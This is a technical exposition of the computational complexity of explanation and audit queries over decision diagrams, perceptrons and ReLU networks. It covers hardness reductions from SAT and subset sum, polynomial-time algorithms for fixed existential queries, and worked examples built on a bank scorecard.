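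The proof replaces partial instances with counts. Given k partial instances, each feature has a *pattern*, the list of its values in those instances, and there are 3ᵏ possible patterns. For x = (1, 0, ⊥) and y = (1, ⊥, 1), the three features have the patterns (1, 1), (0, ⊥) and (⊥, 1). Features with the same pattern are interchangeable for ⊆ and ≼, so the truth of a formula depends only on how many features have each pattern. For example, x ⊆ y holds exactly when no feature has a pattern in which x is defined and y differs from it.

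A quantifier ∃z then becomes a choice of numbers. As in the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, choosing z splits each group of features with the same pattern into three parts, but here only the sizes of the parts matter. With 60 features and no other partial instance already fixed, there are 1,891 ways to choose the three sizes, compared with about 4 × 10²⁸ partial instances. With n features and k partial instances already fixed, there are at most (n + 1)^(2·3ᵏ) ways to choose the sizes. This bound is polynomial in n for any given k, but the exponent is already 54 when k is 3.

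Arenas and colleagues avoid this search by translating the whole query into Presburger arithmetic, the first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. In this theory, it is always possible to rewrite a formula without quantifiers, using only comparisons of sums and tests for divisibility by fixed numbers. A simple case is the query for whether two partial instances have a common extension:

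∃z (x ⊆ z ∧ y ⊆ z).

A feature with the pattern (0, 1) or (1, 0) rules out every z, because z would have to be both 0 and 1 there. For each of the other seven patterns, some value of z works. The quantifier-free version of the query is therefore "the number of features with pattern (0, 1) or (1, 0) is zero", which takes one pass to check. The rewriting depends only on the query, so the same one works for any number of features.

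This method does not reduce the work for the queries in the SAT reduction. With one b per clause, the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of clauses, so every feature can soon have its own pattern. In the four-condition example above, p, q and s already have three different patterns. Splitting a group of one feature into three parts means choosing that feature's value, so there are again 3ⁿ possibilities.

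For fixed queries, the same growth is part of the constant factor. The size of the translated formula grows roughly as 3ʷ, where w is the largest number of variables in use at once, which is about 3.5 billion for w = 20. Arenas and colleagues had already stated the theorem in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, but their software there covered only some queries because, they explained, one polynomial-time subroutine had a "prohibitively large" constant factor.

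The theorem does not extend to queries that mention Pos. Counting patterns is no longer enough to determine the answer, because a model can accept 10 and reject 01 although both contain a single 1. For ReLU networks, evaluating even the fixed query ∃x Pos(x) is NP-hard.

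## Why a single quantifier is already hard over a ReLU network

The query ∃x Pos(x) is true when a model accepts at least one instance. Checking this for a ReLU network is as hard as SAT, because any Boolean formula can be computed by a small network. That network accepts at least one instance exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

### Logic gates from ReLU units

Barceló and colleagues build the network one logic gate at a time. Write relu(z) for max(0, z). When every input is 0 or 1, single ReLU units compute these operations:

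| Operation | Unit |
|---|---|
| NOT x | relu(1 − x) |
| x₁ AND … AND xₘ | relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) |
| none of x₁, …, xₘ | relu(1 − x₁ − … − xₘ) |

The AND unit outputs 1 only if the sum reaches m, so all m inputs must be 1. The last row is the AND unit with each xᵢ replaced by 1 − xᵢ, so it outputs 1 only if every input is 0. OR takes two units, one to check that no input is 1 and another to negate the result.

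The outputs are again 0 or 1, so they can serve as inputs to further gates. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬r, for example, becomes a network with three hidden layers. The last three columns show what each unit outputs for three instances, with the features in the order p, q, r:

| Layer | Unit | Meaning | 100 | 101 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ = relu(1 − p − q) | neither p nor q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
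| 1 | u₂ = relu(1 − r) | ¬r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | u₃ = relu(1 − u₁) | p ∨ q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | u₄ = relu(u₂) | ¬r, copied | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | u₅ = relu(u₃ + u₄ − 1) | (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | step(2u₅ − 1) | accept or reject | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copy u₄ is needed because a unit receives inputs only from the layer directly before it, and p ∨ q takes one more layer to compute than ¬r. Copying takes only one unit here because relu(x) = x when x is 0 or 1. A value that could be negative would take two units, using z = relu(z) − relu(−z), as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows. The output unit computes step(2u₅ − 1) rather than step(u₅) because step(0) is 1, so the network would otherwise accept every input.

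Each gate becomes at most two units, plus at most one copy per layer, so the translation takes polynomial time. It also works for Boolean circuits, where one gate's output can feed several others.

### From formulas to queries

The reduction from SAT maps a formula φ to the network for φ and the query ∃x Pos(x). Partial instances do not affect the answer, because Pos is false of all of them. Evaluating the query over ReLU networks is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, since an accepted instance is a short proof that the answer is "yes". The negation, ∀x ¬Pos(x), is true exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, and evaluating it is co-NP-complete. Neither query uses ⊆ or any particular partial instance, so all the difficulty comes from the model.

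For the co-NP half, Barceló and colleagues instead use ∀x Pos(x), which they intend to mean that φ is a tautology (true under every assignment). But partial instances make this query false for every model, as explained earlier, so a program that always prints "no" evaluates it correctly without reading the network.

The theorem is still true. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so the reduction can use the network for ¬φ and the query ∀x ¬Pos(x). Restricting the original query to full instances would also work, but Full contains its own quantifier, so that version would not show that one quantifier is enough for hardness.

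Questions about a particular group are at least as hard. If u is undefined everywhere, asking whether the model accepts anyone in the group u is the same as asking whether ∃x Pos(x) holds. The completion check is therefore hard for networks, although it is easy for decision diagrams and perceptrons.

### One hidden layer is enough

Depth is not what makes the query hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a reduction from SAT with three literals per clause that uses a single hidden layer. Each clause gets one hidden unit, which outputs 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. One of their example formulas is

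(x₀ ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃).

Its three units are

- v₁ = relu(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
- v₂ = relu(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- v₃ = relu(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

and the output is step(−v₁ − v₂ − v₃), which is 1 only if all three units are 0. The instance 0100 violates the third clause, so v₃ = 1 and the network rejects it. Changing the last feature to 1 satisfies the clause, and the network accepts 0101. Each clause rules out two of the 16 instances, with no overlap, so the network accepts ten.

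For n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange's network has m + 2n hidden units. Its inputs are real numbers, and 2n of the units force each input to be 0 or 1. If the inputs are already binary, those 2n units always contribute the same constant, so the other m units are enough.

Sälzer and Lange prove that, for real inputs, the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias is 0, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the two nonzero numbers.

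### Two hidden units are enough

The network above grows with the number of clauses, but if the weights can be large, two hidden units are enough for any number of features. The reduction is from the *subset-sum* problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers w₁, …, wₙ add up to a target a. Subset sum is NP-complete, as *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) notes when using it in another hardness proof about neural networks.

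Let feature i be 1 if the subset includes wᵢ, so that the sum of the subset is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The network outputs

step(½ − relu(w·x − a) − relu(a − w·x)).

At most one of the two hidden units is positive, and their sum is the distance between w·x and a. This distance is a whole number, so the output is 1 only if the distance is 0. The network therefore accepts exactly the subsets that add up to a. A bias of 0 would also work, as in the earlier network for "exactly three of the five features", but ½ leaves room for rounding errors.

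Take the weights 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58, with target 92:

| Instance | w·x | relu(w·x − 92) | relu(92 − w·x) | Input to step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 92 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 11001 | 95 | 3 | 0 | −2½ | 0 |
| 01001 | 81 | 0 | 11 | −10½ | 0 |

With a target of 92, the network accepts 10110 and rejects the other 31 instances, but with a target of 93 it rejects all 32. The two networks differ only in their biases, by 1, and one cannot tell from the targets alone which network accepts an instance.

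In complexity theory, an *exact threshold gate* is a function that tests whether w·x equals a. Counting the inputs it accepts means counting the solutions of a subset-sum problem, and *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (2018) uses this connection to sum such gates over all inputs.

With only one hidden unit, the query is easy. The unit computes relu(w·x + b), which never decreases as w·x grows. Unless the network gives every instance the same answer, it accepts either when w·x is large enough or when it is small enough, depending on the sign of the output weight. A network with one hidden unit is therefore equivalent to a perceptron. To find out whether it accepts anything, an auditor needs to try only two instances. One maximizes w·x by having a 1 for every positive weight and 0 elsewhere, and the other minimizes it by having a 1 for every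 negative weight and 0 elsewhere.

Adding more layers of one unit each doesn't change this, because the output is still monotone in w·x. The second unit matters because it lets the network accept a value in the middle and reject those on both sides.

The threshold between easy and hard is different for real-valued inputs. If features could take fractional values, the target 93 would be easy to reach by adding 1/23 of the second feature to 10110. Sälzer and Lange show that for real inputs the problem takes polynomial time whenever the number of ReLU units is bounded. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with unlimited depth and a single real input between 0 and 1, the problem is easy with one unit per layer and NP-complete with four.

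### The two-unit network needs large weights

The subset-sum reduction depends on writing the weights in binary, where a 60-bit number can be as large as 10¹⁸. When the weights are small, an auditor can list every sum possible with the first feature, then with the first two, and so on. With 60 features and weights of at most 1,000, no sum exceeds 60,000, so this takes fewer than four million steps. The algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because the number of steps is polynomial in n and the *size* of the weights, but not in the number of bits.

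With 60-bit weights, the two hidden units together take up less than a kilobyte, but the list could grow to 2⁶⁰ sums. A better method is to split the features in half, list the 2³⁰ sums for each half, and look for a pair of sums, one from each list, that adds up to the target. Each list has about a billion entries, which is feasible. With 200 features, however, each list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

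The listing method also works for other networks with small integer weights and a fixed number k of units in the first hidden layer. The network's output depends only on the k weighted sums computed by these units, so the method only needs to list the combinations of sums that can occur. If the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most W, there are at most (W + 1)ᵏ combinations. This bound is polynomial in W for a fixed k, but not if k grows with the number of features.

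If each gate has at most two inputs, the weights and biases in the gate construction are all −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the hardness comes from the number of units rather than from large weights. An auditor therefore cannot make the query easy for all networks just by rounding the weights. Barceló and colleagues observe that if the weights are integers in unary notation, where the number 1,000 takes up 1,000 symbols, counting accepted completions takes polynomial time for perceptrons but remains #P-complete for networks.

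### Whether two perceptrons always agree

For a single perceptron, ∃x Pos(x) is easy to check, because it is enough to try the instance with the largest weighted sum. Comparing two perceptrons is hard for the same reason that the two-unit network is hard.

Suppose the bank's scorecard gives an applicant 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 points for five features and accepts anyone with at least 92 points. The bank then raises the cut-off to 93. Both scorecards are perceptrons with the same weights, and their decisions differ exactly for applicants who score 92, of which there is only one, 10110. Raising the cut-off again from 93 to 94 changes no decisions, because no combination of features scores 93.

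Two perceptrons with the same integer weights w and thresholds a and a + 1 agree on every instance exactly when no subset of the weights adds up to a. Evaluating ∀x (Pos₁(x) ↔ Pos₂(x)) over two perceptrons is therefore co-NP-hard. It is also in co-NP, since a single applicant who gets different answers is a counterexample. The one-sided query ∃x (Pos₁(x) ∧ ¬Pos₂(x)), which is true if the new scorecard rejects anyone the old one accepted, is NP-complete by the same argument.

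Barceló and colleagues call the equivalence problem NP-hard. This is correct if a reduction may swap yes and no answers, but under the definition used here, the problem is co-NP-hard.

A single perceptron can also contain both cut-offs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds one feature with weight ½ to a subset-sum problem and sets the threshold to a + ¼. The other features must then add up to at least a if the extra feature is 1, and at least a + 1 if it is 0. The extra feature therefore affects some decision exactly when a subset adds up to a, so even for a perceptron, it is hard to decide whether a feature with a non-zero weight ever affects the decision.

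Voting rules lead to similar problems. A voting body whose members have different numbers of votes is a perceptron without negative weights, with the quota for passing a motion as its threshold. Such a body is *proper* if a group of members and all the members outside it can never both reach the quota. Deciding whether a body is proper is co-NP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008). If the quota is exactly half of all votes, the body is proper unless its members can split into two groups with equal votes. Deciding whether such a split exists is another NP-complete problem about sums.

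Comparing perceptrons is easy again when the weights are small, because an auditor can list the possible pairs of scores. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method that turns a perceptron with integer weights into an OBDD. The number of nodes is at most proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

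Their experiments suggest that trained perceptrons often don't need large weights. They trained a perceptron with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using ten random seeds. Average accuracy was 98.6% with the weights rounded to two digits, and still about 97.8% with one digit. At five digits, the conversion ran out of memory all ten times. But rounding can change some decisions, so a proof that two rounded perceptrons agree does not show that the originals do.

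### What an auditor can prove

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's network ever accepts an applicant from a group that it should always reject. If the auditor finds such an applicant, anyone with access to the network can confirm the finding by running the network once on that applicant, no matter how long the search took.

If there is no such applicant, the auditor may have no comparably short proof. A list of every rejected application would be a proof, but with m open features it would have 2ᵐ entries. Some networks do allow a short proof. For example, a subset-sum network with even weights and an odd target rejects everything, because even numbers can't add up to an odd one. But no known kind of proof is short for every network that rejects everything, and if one existed, NP would equal co-NP.

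Random testing is a poor substitute for an exact check. If a subset-sum network with 60 features accepts exactly one instance, a million random tests have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

Safety checks usually need the harder kind of answer, a proof that every input gets an acceptable output. *Complete verifiers*, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, are programs that certify "for all" statements like this one for networks with real-valued inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether such a statement holds is co-NP-complete even for networks with four units per layer.

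The question determines whether "yes" or "no" has a short proof. If a bank is accused of rejecting every unmarried parent, it can refute the charge by pointing to one it accepted, while its accuser would have to show that it would accept none.

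## How decision diagrams and perceptrons answer short queries quickly

One pass through an FBDD or a perceptron is enough to evaluate ∃x Pos(x). One pass is also enough for the *completion check*, which determines whether the model accepts all, some or none of the completions of a partial instance. Barceló and colleagues use this check to evaluate, in polynomial time, any fixed query whose quantifiers are all existential or all universal.

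### The completion check

In an FBDD, the check starts at the nodes that test a feature with a defined value, and deletes the edge for the opposite value. It then follows the remaining edges from the start node. If they lead only to accept leaves, the model accepts every completion. If they lead only to reject leaves, it accepts none, and if they lead to both, it accepts some. The nine-node diagram for the running example gives these results:

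| Partial instance | Nodes still reachable | Leaves still reachable | Completions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) | A, C, F | accept | all 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, ⊥, ⊥) | A, B, D | reject | none |
| (⊥, 1, ⊥, 1, ⊥) | all except D | both | 7 of 8 |

The check is correct because each remaining path has a completion that follows it. We can build one by taking the feature values along the path and giving any untested features arbitrary values. The values along the path cannot conflict, since no path tests a feature twice.

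A similar pass counts the completions the model accepts. It gives each accept leaf the value 1 and each reject leaf the value 0, then works backwards from the leaves. Each node gets the average of its two successors' values if its feature is undefined, and otherwise the value of its one remaining successor. For (⊥, 1, ⊥, 1, ⊥), the start node gets 7/8, so the model accepts 7 of the 8 completions. Adding whole numbers instead of averaging would give the wrong count in this diagram, because a path that skips a feature stands for several completions. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by first adding nodes until every path tests every feature, which multiplies the size by at most roughly the number of features.

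The check fails if a path may test a feature twice. Suppose a diagram over two features a and b first checks that a = b, then that a = 1 and b = 0. The edges for a = 1, b = 1, a = 1, b = 0 form a path to the accept leaf, but no instance can follow it because b would have to be both 1 and 0. The diagram rejects every instance, even though its accept leaf is reachable.

This construction extends to SAT. Each occurrence of a variable in the formula gets its own feature. The top half of the diagram checks that all features for the same variable have the same value. The bottom half goes through the clauses one at a time, testing features until one makes the clause true. Each half tests a feature at most once, so any path through the whole diagram tests it at most twice. The diagram is about as large as the formula, and it accepts at least one instance exactly when the formula is satisfiable. *Quantum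 Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams with Repeated Tests* notes that deciding whether such "read-twice" diagrams accept any instance is NP-complete.

Repeated tests are not a problem in a decision tree. Only one path leads to each node, so the result of a repeated test is already known, and Amarilli and colleagues remove the test. In a shared diagram, paths with different values for the same variable can meet at one node. In the example with a and b, the second test of a can be reached with either a = b = 0 or a = b = 1, so neither of its edges is redundant.

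For a perceptron, the check needs only two sums. The highest possible sum sets each undefined feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative, and the lowest possible sum does the opposite. The model accepts some completion if the highest sum reaches the threshold, and every completion if the lowest does. With weights 4, 3, −2 and −5 and threshold 3:

| Partial instance | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Completions accepted |
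|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, ⊥, 0) | 5 | 7 | all |
| (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) | −3 | 7 | some |
| (⊥, 0, ⊥, 1) | −7 | −1 | none |

In a ReLU network, the best value for a feature may depend on the other features. In the subset-sum network, for instance, switching on a feature can bring the sum closer to the target or push it past. Deciding whether a network accepts at least one completion of a partial instance is NP-complete, and Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether a partial instance is a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete.

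### The algorithm for fixed queries

A query with only "there is" quantifiers has the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₘ α, where α contains no quantifiers. The algorithm first replaces each x = y by x ⊆ y ∧ y ⊆ x, and works out any statement that contains no variables, such as Pos(b) for a given instance b. It then looks for suitable values of the variables:

1. List every way of making the remaining basic statements true or false, and keep the combinations that make α true. Carry out the remaining steps for each of these.
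2. Turn each true subsumption statement that involves a given partial instance b into constraints on single features. If b ⊆ x is true, x has b's value wherever b is defined. If x ⊆ b is true, each feature of x has either b's value or ⊥.
3. For each false subsumption statement, guess a *witness*, which is a feature where the subsumption fails, together with the variables' values there. If x ⊆ b is false, for example, x must have a defined value at some feature where b has a different value or ⊥. The algorithm tries every combination of witnesses.
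4. Propagate the values. If x ⊆ y is true, every defined value in x must also appear in y. If Pos(x) is also true, then x is full, so y must equal x. Discard the combination if a feature would need two different values.
5. If a variable does not have to satisfy Pos, set all its remaining features to ⊥. This makes Pos false, as required if the combination has ¬Pos(x). If no features remain, run the model on x to check.
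6. If a variable does have to satisfy Pos, its values so far form a partial instance. Use the completion check to find out whether the model accepts at least one completion.

The query is true if some combination passes every step. Only step 6 is a problem for ReLU networks. The other steps require at most running the model on a complete instance, which is fast for all three kinds of model.

To answer a query with only "for all" quantifiers, the algorithm evaluates its negation, which has only "there is" quantifiers, and reverses the answer. Arenas and colleagues prove the same result for decision trees, OBDDs and perceptrons.

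The running time is polynomial only because the query is fixed. With n features, a false subsumption statement has at most 4n possible witnesses, so r such statements have at most (4n)^r combinations of witnesses. For 60 features, that is about 14 million combinations when r is 3, but about 6 × 10²³ when r is 10. The SAT reduction for long queries with one quantifier produces a false subsumption statement for every clause, so r grows with the number of clauses and the method takes exponential time.

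The requirement in step 6 is also the weakest possible, because whether the model accepts some completion of u is itself a query with one "there is", namely ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x). So for any class of models that run in polynomial time, all such fixed queries are easy exactly when this one is. The algorithm does not have to check whether the model accepts *every* completion, so it also works for formulas in disjunctive normal form, even though deciding whether such a formula accepts every instance is co-NP-complete.

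Many explanation queries fall outside the theorem because they use Full, which contains a "for all". The FOIL formula for a sufficient reason, for example, mixes both quantifiers. If the auditor supplies both the instance and the proposed reason, the completion check still answers the query directly. But Arenas and colleagues prove that some fixed queries with mixed quantifiers are NP-hard even for decision trees.

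### A worked example

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on the running example. The given partial instances are b₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and b₂ = (⊥, 1, ⊥, 1, ⊥), and the query is

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ Pos(b₁) ∧ (x ⊆ b₁ ∨ b₂ ⊆ x) ∧ ¬(x = b₁)).

Pos(b₁) is true because b₁ has four 1s, so it can be dropped. Expanding the equality leaves four basic statements: Pos(x), x ⊆ b₁, b₂ ⊆ x and b₁ ⊆ x. Of the 16 combinations of truth values, four make the formula true, all of them with Pos(x) true:

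| x ⊆ b₁ | b₂ ⊆ x | b₁ ⊆ x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | impossible |
| true | false | false | impossible |
| false | true | true | impossible |
| false | true | false | possible |

The first three rows fail because x and b₁ are both full, so if either subsumes the other, they are equal and both statements are true.

In the last row, b₂ ⊆ x sets features 2 and 4 of x to 1. Since x ⊆ b₁ is false, x must differ from b₁ at one of the other features, with a 0 at feature 1 or 3, or a 1 at feature 5. The algorithm can choose a 0 at feature 1, which is also a witness that b₁ ⊆ x is false, since b₁ has a 1 there.

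The values so far are (0, 1, ⊥, 1, ⊥), and the completion check finds that the model accepts some completions. One is 01110, so the query is true. (The printed example sets feature 2 to 0 at one point and suggests 01001, which the model rejects, but its final answer is also 01110.)

Queries with two variables work in the same way. To ask whether the model accepts at least two applicants in a group u, an auditor can write

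∃x ∃y (Pos(x) ∧ Pos(y) ∧ u ⊆ x ∧ u ⊆ y ∧ ¬(x ⊆ y)).

Both x and y are full, so a witness is a feature where one is 0 and the other is 1. Swapping x and y changes nothing, so the algorithm can assume that x has the 0. Each possible witness then needs two completion checks, so 60 features need at most 120. In the running example with u = (1, 1, 0, ⊥, ⊥), feature 4 is a witness. Setting it to 0 for x and 1 for y gives (1, 1, 0, 0, ⊥) and (1, 1, 0, 1, ⊥), and the model accepts a completion of each, 11001 and 11010.

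A query for "at least three" applicants, or any other fixed number, needs one variable per applicant and a condition that each pair differs. Answering such a query for a perceptron takes polynomial time, even though Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the exact number is #P-complete.

### Some small networks have no small diagram

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the diagram. Converting a network to an equivalent FBDD first does not always give a fast method, because some functions have small networks but only enormous FBDDs. Exponential lower bounds for FBDDs have been known for decades, as *A Lower Bound for Read-Once Parity Branching Programs* (2026) notes.

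A standard example is a classifier that takes an n × n grid of features and accepts if every row and every column contains exactly one 1. The grid could represent a rota that gives each of n workers one of n shifts. For each row and each column with sum s, a ReLU network computes relu(s − 1) and relu(1 − s), and it accepts if all of these are 0. This needs four hidden units per worker, or 400 for n = 100, and every weight is 0, 1 or −1.

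An FBDD for the same function needs an enormous number of nodes. The path for any accepted rota must test all n of the rota's 1s. If it skipped one, changing that 1 to 0 would not change the path, so the diagram would wrongly accept a rota with an idle worker. We then mark the node that the path reaches just after testing half of the 1s.

Suppose two accepted rotas x and y have the same marked node. Let a new rota consist of the 1s that x has before this node and the 1s that y has after it. No path tests a feature twice, so the new rota follows x's path to the node and y's path from there, and the diagram accepts it. Each worker and each shift must therefore appear exactly once in it. This is only possible if x and y use the same workers and the same shifts before the node.

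Once these workers and shifts are fixed, there are (n/2)! ways to match them and (n/2)! ways to match the rest. Each node is therefore the marked node of at most ((n/2)!)² rotas. Since there are n! rotas, the diagram needs at least n!/((n/2)!)² nodes. For n = 100, this is about 10²⁹.

Even a single perceptron can have this problem. De Colnet (2021), in *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, gives the feature in row i and column j the weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(n+j−1) and sets the threshold to 2^(2n) − 1. For n = 2, the threshold is 15 and the weights are:

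| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 10 |

Both valid rotas add up to 15, as 5 + 10 and 9 + 6. A valid rota for any n adds each power of 2 from 1 to 2^(2n−1) once, which gives exactly the threshold. The perceptron also accepts some invalid rotas, such as one that adds up to 9 + 10 = 19, but the argument about shared nodes still works. Combining x and y in both possible ways gives two rotas whose sums total twice the threshold. The diagram accepts both, so neither sum is below the threshold, and both must equal it. The threshold is a string of 1s in binary, and each power of 2 appears at most twice in a combined rota. Starting from the lowest bit, we find that each appears exactly once, so both combinations are valid rotas.

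For n = 100, the perceptron has 10,000 weights of at most 200 bits each, which fit in 250 kilobytes, while the smallest FBDD has at least 10²⁹ nodes. This lower bound does not assume P ≠ NP, unlike the earlier result that no polynomial-time translation turns every perceptron into an OBDD or a decision tree.

DNNF circuits consist of ANDs and ORs, with negation only on the inputs, and the two inputs of an AND never depend on the same feature. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) shows that FBDDs are a special case of DNNF, and that DNNF circuits can be much smaller. DNNF circuits also allow a fast test for an accepted completion, so the algorithm for "there is" queries works on them too. But De Colnet proves that for these perceptrons, even the smallest DNNF circuit is exponentially large in n.

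A perceptron can lack a small OBDD only if its weights are large, because Shi and colleagues' conversion gives a small OBDD when the weights are small. A network with small weights may still have no small OBDD, and the rota network is an example. Some trained networks do have diagrams small enough to build and query. A diagram can always be converted into a network of polynomial size, because it is easy to write as a Boolean circuit, and the gate construction turns the circuit into a network.

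### Comparing two diagrams

The algorithm assumes there is only one model. If a query contains both Pos₁(x) and ¬Pos₂(x), the completion check can find an instance that the old model accepts and one that the new model rejects, but these may be different instances.

For FBDDs, the query ∃x (Pos₁(x) ∧ ¬Pos₂(x)) is NP-complete. Hardness follows from the read-twice diagram for SAT. Each of its two halves is an FBDD, and some instance passes both exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Take the top half as the old model and the bottom half, with its accept and reject leaves swapped, as the new one. An instance then passes both original halves exactly when the old model accepts it and the new one rejects it.

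Surprisingly, it is easier to find out whether two FBDDs agree on *every* instance. Blum, Chandra and Wegman (1980), in *Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time*, gave a fast randomized test. The version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 24* runs both diagrams on random numbers instead of 0s and 1s:

1. Choose a prime p that is at least three times the number of features, and do all arithmetic modulo p.
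2. Give each feature a random value from 0 to p − 1, and use the same values for both diagrams.
3. Label the start node 1. At a node with label v that tests a feature with value a, the edge for 1 gets the label va and the edge for 0 gets v(1 − a). Every other node's label is the sum of the labels on its incoming edges.
4. Compare the total labels of the accept leaves. If they differ, the diagrams are not equivalent.

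If every value is 0 or 1, the label is 1 along the instance's path and 0 elsewhere, so the total is just the diagram's ordinary output. For other values, the total is a polynomial. For two features with values a = 3 and b = 5, and p = 7:

| Diagram | Polynomial | Total modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one is 1, testing a first | a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b | 6 |
| exactly one is 1, testing b first | b(1 − a) + (1 − b)a | 6 |
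| at least one is 1 | a + (1 − a)b | 0 |

The two diagrams for "exactly one" have the same polynomial, so they always agree. The polynomials for "exactly one" and "at least one" differ by ab, which is 0 for only 13 of the 49 possible pairs of values.

In an FBDD, no path multiplies by the same feature twice, so no exponent in the polynomial is greater than 1. The polynomial's values on 0s and 1s therefore determine it, so equivalent diagrams have the same polynomial and always pass the test. If two diagrams are not equivalent, their polynomials differ, and by the Schwartz–Zippel theorem they have the same total at random values with probability at most n/p, which is at most one third. A larger prime lowers this bound, and with 60 features and a prime above 10¹⁸, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶.

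If a diagram tests a variable more than once, the method could report that it differs from an equivalent diagram. A diagram that tests the variable a twice can have a² in its polynomial where an equivalent diagram has a. These terms are equal when a is 0 or 1, but not for most other values.

When Barceló and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for checking FBDD equivalence without randomness. OBDDs have such a method, which *Restrictive Acceptance Suffices for Equivalence Problems* credits to Fortune, Hopcroft and Schmidt. For perceptrons, equivalence is co-NP-complete, so it is easier to check for FBDDs than for perceptrons.

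If the test reports a difference, the auditor can use a few more tests to find an applicant on whom the models disagree. These are needed because the random values do not describe a real applicant. The auditor sets the first feature to 0 in both diagrams and repeats the test. If the diagrams still differ, the feature stays at 0; otherwise it becomes 1. After doing the same for each remaining feature, the auditor has a complete application and can run both models on it to confirm that they give different answers.

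## Explanation and bias questions compared across the three kinds of model

A rejected applicant might want to know the fewest changes that would have got them accepted, or which facts about them were enough to guarantee the rejection. An auditor might ask what share of a group the model accepts. Barceló and colleagues classified four such questions for each kind of model, where the number k is part of the input:

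| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k features of this instance change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this part of the instance a sufficient reason? | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Does the instance have a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions of this partial instance does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

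### The fewest features to flip

For an FBDD, the algorithm works backwards from the leaves, giving each node the smallest number of flips needed to get from there to a leaf with the opposite answer. If the model accepts the instance, reject leaves get 0 and accept leaves get ∞. Every other node gets either the number of the successor that the instance leads to or the number of its other successor plus 1 for the flip needed to reach it, whichever is smaller.

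For the instance 11110 and the nine-node diagram in the running example, nodes D, G and I get 0, nodes B, E and H get 1, and nodes A, C and F get 2. A is the start node, so two flips are needed. This is correct because the instance has four 1s and the model still accepts inputs with three. The flips along a path never conflict, since no path tests a feature twice.

An algorithm can find the fewest feature flips that change a perceptron's decision by ranking the features. Suppose the model accepts the instance, and call the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds the threshold the *surplus*. The *importance* of a feature is the amount by which flipping it lowers the sum, which is its weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if the feature is 0. The algorithm flips the most important features first, until the sum has fallen by more than the surplus. If flipping the k most important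 features doesn't lower the sum enough, flipping any other k features won't either. For a rejected instance, the same method works with the signs reversed.

The bank's scorecard gave 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 points for five features and accepted anyone with at least 92. An applicant with all five features has 173 points, 81 more than needed. The applicant would still be accepted without the 58-point feature, but would be rejected without both the 58-point and 47-point features.

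For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues reduce from *vertex cover*, the NP-complete problem of choosing at most k vertices of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen end. The network has one feature per vertex and accepts if every edge has an end with value 1. For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, it computes the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ c). The network rejects 000, and the smallest sets of features that can be flipped to make it accept are the smallest vertex covers, here any two vertices.

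Setting every feature to 1 always produces an instance that this network accepts, but finding one close to the starting point is difficult.

### The smallest sufficient reason

The completion check tests a proposed sufficient reason in one pass over an FBDD or a perceptron. For networks, the test is co-NP-complete, because the partial instance with every feature undefined is a sufficient reason exactly when the network gives every input the same output.

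Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is still easy for a perceptron. In the worst completion of a partial instance, each undefined feature takes whichever value gives the lower sum, so leaving a feature undefined reduces the sum by its importance, or by nothing if its importance is negative. A part of an accepted instance is a sufficient reason exactly when the total reduction from the undefined features is at most the surplus. To keep as few features as possible, the algorithm drops the least important ones first.

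For the applicant with 173 points, dropping the features worth 14, 23 and 31 removes 68 points, which is within the surplus of 81. Dropping the one worth 47 as well would remove 115, more than the surplus. The smallest sufficient reason therefore keeps the features worth 47 and 58.

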